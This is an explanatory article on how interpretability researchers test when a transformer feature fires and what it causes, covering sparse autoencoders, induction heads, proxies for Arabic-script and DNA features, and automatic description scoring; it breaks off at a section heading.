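# How researchers establish when a feature in a transformer activates and what it causes

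## Background: transformers, features and induction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Most of the work today concerns language models, and its usual unit is the *feature*, a direction in a model's internal activations that seems to stand for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or the fact that an earlier word is due to appear again. A researcher who calls a direction a feature is claiming both that it is active on particular inputs and that it affects what the model does with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes both claims in its definition, which requires a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to it.

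### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a prediction of the token that comes next. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with perhaps a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of layers then changes the vector at each position. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network), and each part adds its output to the vector already there:

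```
h'     = h  + Attention(h)
h_next = h' + MLP(h')
```

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing of its own. Components read from it and add to it, and a later component has access to an earlier one's results only through it. Since everything enters by addition, the vector at any depth equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier attention and MLP parts, and researchers can take the sum apart again to see what each part put in. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a fixed input it comes to roughly a multiplication by a constant, so the sum still comes apart.)

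After the last layer, the *unembedding matrix* turns the final residual stream vector into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The matrix holds one vector per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the final residual stream vector, computed by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. So if a component adds a vector to the residual stream that points the same way as the unembedding vector of "sat", the logit of "sat" goes up, unless a later component cancels the addition.

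The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's *neurons*. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Attention moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three different matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at an earlier position gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the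 result to the residual stream at the query's position.

Elhage and colleagues observed that this computation has two parts. The query and key matrices, or *QK circuit*, determine where a head attends. The value and output matrices, or *OV circuit*, determine what the head copies from there and how the copy affects the prediction. In one-layer models, this split often causes errors. For example, a head might attend from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps it predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit receives only "keep", not the word the head is attending from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

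Newer models use variants of these parts. In Llama 3, for instance, groups of heads share their keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. Both models still add the outputs of their attention heads and MLPs to a residual stream.

### Why single neurons and heads are hard to name

Neurons are the obvious place to look for nameable units. Some have a clear meaning, but many are *polysemantic*, which means they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

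Heads have the same problem. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined by hand the ten features that each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads contributes to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. That figure rests on human judgment of a small sample of features per head. They also checked one head without using features. Head 10.2 (in layer 10) appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to continue the random-looking strings at the end of web links. They built a dataset for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 did the most damage on both datasets.

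A common explanation for polysemanticity is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced it in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network represented more than two, at angles narrower or wider than a right angle. Overlapping directions cause *interference*, where the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence (or absence) of another. Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a very large number of directions that are almost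 at right angles. Any single neuron then overlaps with many of these directions, so it responds to many features.

Superposition is still unproven in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because they can also arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for context A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though the network has no superposition.

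The idea that a feature is a direction is also an assumption, and it has known exceptions, as some concepts seem to occupy curved or many-dimensional structures. Most methods for studying features start from this assumption because it holds well enough in enough cases.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The main tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. For an activation vector x it computes

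```
z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x = W_dec z + b_dec + error
```

Here z has one entry per SAE feature, and usually many times more entries than x. Each feature has an *encoder vector*, which is a row of W_enc, and a *decoder vector*, which is a column of W_dec. The feature's *activation* is the dot product of its encoder vector with x, plus a bias, or zero if the result is negative. The SAE multiplies the decoder vector by this activation and adds the result to its reconstruction of x. The error term is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

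Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty drives most activations to zero. An SAE could lower the penalty without making its activations sparser by shrinking them all and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate, so researchers usually hold the decoder vectors at length one. Later designs replace the ReLU: TopK SAEs keep only the K largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs zero everything below a threshold learned for each feature.

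An example with invented numbers shows the two steps. Suppose x = (2, 0.1) and the SAE has three features, each with the same vector as its encoder and decoder. Every encoder bias is −0.2, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Vector | Dot product with x | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.28 | −1.48 | 0 |

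Only feature 1 is active. The SAE rebuilds x as 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). The bias removes the faint trace of feature 2 but also makes feature 1 a little too weak. Feature 3's score of −1.28 is mostly interference, since three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The ReLU sets this score to zero.

If features 1 and 3 are both truly present at strength 2, then x = (0.8, −1.6). The same arithmetic gives each of them an activation of only 0.6, and the rebuilt vector is far from x. The method depends on features that interfere like this rarely being present together.

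Researchers train SAEs at several places in a model. Bricken and colleagues trained them on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at three sites: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The largest dictionaries have about a million entries. A feature in the residual stream may come from any earlier component, whereas a feature in an attention output must come from that layer's heads. Kissane and colleagues joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end before training, so that each slice of a feature's vector belongs to one known head.

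A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE but a different target. An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and has to produce that MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why one would want this. Say that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP switches on some other feature after it. An experiment on one prompt can reveal the link, but with SAEs alone there is a tangle of neurons in between, and the experiment leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish ones always do. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution is

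```
(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)
```

The second factor comes from the weights alone and is the same for every prompt. Only the first varies with the text.

All of this treats the entries of a learned dictionary as if they were the model's own features, which is open to doubt.

### Induction

The best-understood computation in transformers, and the source of many of the clearest features, is the completion of a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, B is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues first described the mechanism in 2021 and named the heads that carry it out *induction heads*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed it into larger models. They illustrate it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat",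 where the continuation is "sat". It takes two heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one just before it. At "sat" it attends to "cat", and adds to the residual stream there a vector that amounts to "comes after cat". The position now carries its own identity and this mark.
2. In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head forms a query from the token "cat". Its keys come from residual streams that already contain the marks, so the best match is the key at "sat", and most of the attention goes there.
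3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies "sat" into the residual stream at the second "cat", in a form that raises the logit of "sat".

Induction works because the keys carry information from one token back. A head that matched "cat" with "cat" would attend to the first "cat", one position too early. The second step uses the output of the first, so the two heads must be in different layers, and Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

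They checked the account on a two-layer model without MLPs. If the heads match and copy tokens regardless of meaning, they should also work on nonsense. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. The weights also supported the account. In every induction head, the QK matrix, taken together with the previous-token head, tended to match a token with itself, and the OV matrix tended to raise the probability of whatever token the head attended to.

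Weights are much harder to analyse in a large model with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Variants of that test are still standard. For example, *What Survives the Reset* (2026) measures a head's average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, over 16 random sequences of 128 tokens. It counts a head as an induction head if this score is above 0.3.

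Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict better as it gets more text, but they described their evidence for large models as correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt this ability about as little as removing random heads, as long as the heads that do both jobs were kept. The measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, did depend more on induction heads in all but the small models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes related heads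 that copy concepts several tokens long.

The narrower claim about literal copying has stronger support. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), all eight small open models had heads with induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and removing the highest-scoring head reduced copying. Removing the MLP in the same layer had a similar or greater effect, so copying does not depend on the heads alone.

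An induction head works for any tokens A and B, whereas an *induction feature* fires when one particular token is due to come next by induction. One example is the "board" feature that Kissane and colleagues found.

### Three questions about a feature

Suppose an SAE turns up a feature that seems to mean "'sat' is next by induction". A researcher can ask three things about it.

- **When does it fire?** Is it on at the second "cat" in texts like the one above, and off elsewhere?
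- **What computes it?** Does an induction head bring in the information, and from which earlier token?
- **What does it change?** Does the model become more likely to output "sat" because the feature is on?

The encoder vector and the incoming activation determine the answer to the first question. The second question is about how earlier components produced that activation. The third depends on the decoder vector and on everything the model does afterwards, so even a perfect answer to the first question doesn't answer the third.

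Suppose feature 1 from the toy case, whose decoder vector is (1, 0), fires at exactly the right tokens. If the unembedding vector of "sat" is also (1, 0), an activation of 1.8 adds 1.8 to the logit of "sat". If that vector is (0, 1) instead, the same activation adds nothing to it. If the feature's direction also has no effect on the other logits or the later layers, deleting the feature would leave every prediction unchanged. The feature fires on the same texts in either case, so someone who read only those texts would give it the same name.

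This could happen with a real SAE. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns from activations alone, so in principle it can pick up a pattern in the training text that plays no part in the network's function. Because the SAE's training doesn't use a feature's effects on the output, an effect that fits the feature's name is an independent check on the feature.

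## Testing when a feature fires

Researchers find out when a feature fires by running the model over a large body of text, recording the feature's activation at every token, and looking for a description that fits. They then test the description with two measurements. *Specificity* is how often the hypothesised context is present when the feature is on, and *sensitivity* is how often the feature is on when the context is present. A feature that fires on one Arabic word in a thousand and nowhere else is perfectly specific to Arabic but almost completely insensitive to it. A feature that fires on every token has perfect sensitivity but no useful specificity.

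### From examples to a hypothesis

Researchers usually start with the strongest activating examples, which are short passages around the tokens where the feature's activation is highest. They read these on a *feature dashboard*, a page that gathers the data on one feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many of these dashboards. One covers an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B that a language model labeled "various forms of the Arabic script". The page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in that sample. Neuronpedia's dashboards also show the share of tokens on which a feature fires and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses most.

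A feature's top examples often look consistent, but they can miss what it responds to at lower activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A researcher who looked only at its top images would conclude that it responds just to snow.

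The choice of dataset also affects what a neuron appears to respond to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences with the highest activations strongly suggested that the neuron responds to song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, those with the highest activations had nothing to do with song titles.

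Top examples can also share something that the feature ignores. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1. Many of the images that activated it most showed clocks, so the neuron could have been detecting either clocks or the curves of their rims. To test this, they drew plain curves by computer, and some of these activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

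Strong activations are rare, so a random sample of the tokens where a feature is on would contain mostly weak activations. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each, to check whether the feature had a second meaning at lower activations.

Researchers can also narrow down a hypothesis by writing their own test text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and noticed a feature that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python function. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was not a general typo detector either, because it did not fire on typos in English prose but did fire on division by zero, which involves no typo. The researchers concluded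 that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that other features cover other kinds of error.

### Writing a proxy

To measure specificity over millions of tokens, a researcher needs a program that marks where the context is present. Such a program is a *proxy* for the hypothesis. For an induction feature like "board", it has to check the earlier text for a repeated pattern. Bricken and colleagues worked with contexts that are recognisable from their characters, and gave each token the score

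```
log( P(s | context) / P(s) )
```

Here s is a string of tokens that ends at the current token. P(s | context) is the probability of s in text of the hypothesised kind, and P(s) is its probability in the dataset as a whole. A positive score means that s is more likely in the context than in general. The score uses a logarithm because features add to the logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, so one might expect a useful feature to track a log-likelihood. Because the feature may also respond to text before the current token, the researchers scored strings with different starting points and kept the highest score.

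They estimated P(s) by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in s. For DNA, they modelled the context as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Suppose one token in 100,000 is "CAT" (an invented figure). Its probability as DNA is (1/4)³ = 1/64, so the ratio is 100,000/64, or about 1,560, and its natural logarithm is about 7.4. With a score this high, "CAT" would count as DNA even in an ordinary English sentence. They avoided this problem by scoring at least two tokens at a time.

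Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, which permits a shortcut through Bayes' rule:

```
P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)
```

The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s comes from an Arabic block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, and using that share as P(Arabic) gives a score of about 6.6 for purely Arabic strings and −16.4 for the rest, so the proxy is close to a yes-or-no test. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens. For these partial-character tokens, the researchers sampled places where the token occurs and used the share in Arabic script as P(Arabic | s).

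When a proxy and a feature disagree, the proxy may be wrong. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a DNA feature and its proxy, and when they read a sample of the disagreements, the feature was indicating DNA in all but two. The proxy had rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence began. For base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. They attributed this mostly to the proxy being too broad, because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature in the SAE. A low correlation is therefore a reason to read the disagreements before rejecting the hypothesis.

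### The Arabic-script feature

Their most detailed case is a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer, from an SAE with 4,096 features. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share depends heavily on the strength of the activation, as the table shows. The last column is each share divided by 0.13%, the share expected if the feature fired at random.

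| Activation | Share in Arabic script | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | about 190 times |
| All activations | 81% | about 620 times |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 750 times |

The highest possible enrichment is about 770 times, if every token the feature fires on is Arabic. Among the weakest activations, a quarter fall on Arabic tokens, which is still about 190 times the base rate. By Bayes' rule, enrichment also equals the feature's firing rate on Arabic tokens divided by its rate on all tokens, so the feature is about 620 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on an average one. It is about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one, because the odds of Arabic rise from 0.13 : 99.87 to 81 : 19 when it fires.

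None of these figures determines sensitivity. If the feature fired on every Arabic token, it would be active on 0.13/0.81, or about 0.16%, of all tokens. If it were active on 0.08% of tokens with the same specificity, it would miss half the Arabic ones.

To measure specificity and sensitivity together, Bricken and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy, thresholded at zero, over 40 million tokens. It was 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a similar Hebrew feature. If the context is rare and both the feature and the proxy are either on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity. With a specificity of 81%, a correlation of 0.74 would mean a sensitivity of about 68%. But real activations vary in strength, which lowers the correlation even if the feature never misses a token. So 0.74 is good evidence of a close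 match, but we can't tell from it how much Arabic the feature misses.

### How much weak activations matter

If only a quarter of the weakest activations are on Arabic script, the feature may not really be an Arabic-script feature. But Bricken and colleagues argued that it matters most to interpret strong activations correctly, because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. To account for this, they used an *expected-value plot*, which weights each activation by its strength. A feature's average activation is the sum of a × p(a) over all activation levels a, where p(a) is the share of tokens at that level. The plot shows how much each level contributes to this sum and which contexts the contribution comes from.

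Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, with these invented numbers:

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens in context | Total activation | Activation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| Together | 100 | 40 | 200 | 170 |

The context is present at only 40% of the tokens but accounts for 85% of the total activation. Most of the Arabic-script feature's total activation also came from Arabic text.

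The expected-value plot comes from Cammarata and colleagues. Their curve neuron fired on 11% of the dataset, mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. Almost all the images that activated the neuron strongly showed curves, but they were too rare to show up on an ordinary frequency plot. In the expected-value plot, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. When they visualised which parts of the images had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated, which gave some support to this explanation.

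Weighting by strength makes sense if a feature's effect is proportional to its activation. This is nearly true in a one-layer model, because the MLP's output goes straight to the unembedding. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, an activation of 8 changes every logit 16 times as much as an activation of 0.5. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the case rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments, such as the many linear paths from one layer to the next. But a later layer can also stop the effect from growing with the activation. If two later neurons compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 1) from a feature's activation a, and the second is subtracted from the first, the result rises until a reaches 1 and then stays constant. An activation of 8 then has no more effect than an activation of 1, but the expected-value plot gives it eight times the weight.

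Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations down to zero in Claude 3 Sonnet's features can improve specificity without much increase in the SAE's reconstruction error. This suggests that weak activations add little to the reconstruction, but a small change in the reconstruction could still matter in a later layer.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the question directly in ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured, for each image, how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the changes:

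| Images with the highest activation | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% by activation had between seven and eight times the average impact, but weaker activations are so numerous that their combined impact was larger. The top 10% of images accounted for 39% of the impact in the last group of layers, compared with 12% in the first layer. These percentages may not hold for SAE features, which are off on most inputs. Still, the experiment is a good reason to report specificity across the whole range of activations, not only above a convenient threshold.

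### Concepts without a simple proxy

Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA and base64 because simple proxies exist for them. They say that they cherry-picked these features and that a proxy for text about fantasy games, for example, would be hard to write. The four cases show that very specific features exist, but not how common they are.

One of the team scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which intervals came from features and which from neurons. The score, out of 14, measured how consistent the activations and their effects on the output were. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, for which the scorer could not form a hypothesis. A feature's stronger intervals fitted its interpretation better than its weaker ones.

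Templeton and colleagues used a language model to judge how well a feature's activations match its description. They picked features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, and wrote a rubric for the ratings. Claude 3 Opus then rated about 1,000 activations of each feature, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Claude rated the passages with strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions.

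Specificity fell as activations weakened, much as it had for Arabic script. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons, all consistent with the ratings. Activation strength might represent the probability that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE might have separated the features badly, or other features might interfere. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations.

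Again, the researchers had picked features with straightforward interpretations. When they applied the rubric to random features and random neurons from the preceding layer, the features scored higher for specificity.

Grades of this kind are harder to interpret than the Arabic figures. They have no base rate, so researchers cannot calculate enrichment, and they are biased towards broad descriptions. A feature that fired only on the Eiffel Tower would get the top grade for "popular tourist attractions", because every passage it fired on would match. Only a test of sensitivity would show that the description was too broad.

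### Why features stay off when their context is present

The gaps in the Arabic-script feature's activity follow a pattern, and other features fire where it does not. In the examples that Bricken and colleagues looked at, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another feature specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those five. Where the tokenizer had split a letter in two, the main feature fired only on the last token, and a third feature fired on the first.

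When several features respond to the same context, one feature's sensitivity is a poor measure of whether the SAE represents that context. Researchers can instead count a token as covered if any feature in the group fires on it. Adding features to the group can't lower sensitivity, but each one may add false positives, so researchers need to recheck specificity for the whole group.

The gaps are larger for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to test sensitivity because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in each. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a larger, preliminary test of the same four features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of ordinary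 text, each 128 tokens long, for their relevance to each concept. Too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features were off in most of the relevant snippets, even though a single active token in a snippet counted as a success. The brain sciences feature, for instance, did not fire in a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow back through scars in the central nervous system.

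Other features fired on some of the missed snippets. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature was often off. A feature for the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance to tourist attractions, so it detected the concept more sensitively than the tourist attractions feature did. But Anthropic could not account for all the missed snippets with combinations of interpretable features.

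Such a failure could mean that the feature stands for something narrower than its description, or that it fires unreliably even on the inputs it does stand for. To separate these possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature, had it write 10 similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, they found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with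 83% of actual activating examples.

About 6% of the interpretable features were unreliable even on close imitations of their own examples. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a feature for a general topic, such as mathematics, stays off when a feature for a more specific one, such as algebra, is on. SAE training encourages this because it rewards fewer active features.

The 6% figure probably doesn't apply to features that depend on distant text. Tian and colleagues cut each example down to ten tokens on either side of the activating token and kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened examples. An induction feature that relies on an A B pair 200 tokens back would stop firing on these examples and be excluded. They also left out features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens.

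Sensitivity also depends on the SAE's design. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, where a feature can turn off even if its own score doesn't drop, because other features push it out of the top K. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the active features stayed active. Among features close to the cutoff, 94.1% turned off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a feature that tracks a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

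In Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as K rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary width made little difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with sensitivity falling in wider SAEs and rising in SAEs with more active features. Tian and colleagues averaged over a broader mix of features and tested wider dictionaries, which may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues called features rare if they fired between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and left anything rarer out of the averages. They would have excluded a feature like the one for Arabic script, which fires on no more than about 0.16% of tokens.

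## Automatic descriptions of features and how they are checked

Writing a proxy by hand is slow, and an SAE can have millions of features, so researchers give most of the work to a language model. This model, the *explainer*, reads a feature's activating examples and writes a phrase that seems to cover them. A second model, the *scorer*, uses the phrase to predict where the feature activates. The description scores higher when these predictions match the real activations more closely.

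Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure for the neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, each written as a list of tokens and their activations. GPT-4 returned a short description, such as "days of the week".

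Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for automatically describing SAE features. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each passage. If the explainer is given only the strongest activations, its descriptions are concise but fail on weaker ones. If it is given the whole range, its descriptions may be too vague to be useful. Passages this short also leave out the distant repetition that an induction feature can depend on. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do badly on long-range features and left them for future work.

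### Simulation scoring

To score a description, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the description and a new excerpt without the neuron's activations. GPT-4 then *simulated* the neuron by predicting how strongly it would fire at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron is described as "days of the week", and GPT-4 uses that description to predict activations of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 for the five tokens of "See you Monday at noon". If the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, the score is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the neuron also fires on "noon" with a strength of 8, the score drops to 0.61.

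The OpenAI team scored each neuron's description on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. It reported that the vast majority of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 had scores of at least 0.8. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

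Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features this way with Llama 70B would cost $18,700, or $3,600 with a shortcut that commercial models often don't support. They also argued that simulation measures the wrong thing for SAE features, because these are inactive on almost all tokens and predicting whether a feature is active matters more than predicting how strongly.

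### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues instead treat a description as a classifier that separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. They use two main tests, which cost about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features:

- In *detection*, the scorer reads the description and several passages, and answers yes or no to whether each passage activates the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, every passage has some tokens marked. In some passages these are the tokens on which the feature fires, and in others they are not. The scorer has to pick out the passages with correct marks.

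The detection and fuzzing scores are both the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

EleutherAI, the research group that developed the tests, uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The detection results might look like this (the counts are invented):

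| Passages | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that activate the feature | 96 | 4 |
| 100 random ones that do not | 2 | 98 |

The scorer is right about 194 of the 200 passages, for a score of 0.97. The description's *recall*, the share of activating passages that it picks out, is 96%. Its *precision*, the share of the passages it picks out that really activate the feature, is 96/98, or 98%. (In the terms used for proxies, recall is the feature's specificity to the described context and precision is its sensitivity. The names switch because here the description predicts the feature, not the other way round.)

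If the random passages were replaced with 100 that contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", the scorer might answer yes to 95 of them. The score would then fall to 101/200, or about 0.5, and precision to 96/191, or about 50%. The description scored well the first time only because random passages rarely contain "stop".

The first score is also inflated because half the test passages activate the feature. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, a million ordinary passages would include at most 100 that activate the feature. With the error rates in the table, the scorer would find 96 of them but also wrongly flag about 20,000 others, so its precision would be about 0.5%.

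Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Typical scores are well short of perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. A low score doesn't always mean a feature is meaningless, since some features are easier to describe by the output they promote.

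A high average interpretability score is also weak evidence that training has found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoder vectors or activation patterns stayed random, or whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted SAEs averaged 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Small differences between SAEs are also hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, a standard set of tests that includes automatic interpretability. Two metrics other than automatic interpretability failed the audit, and the rest varied more from run to run on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

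### Trying to prove a description wrong

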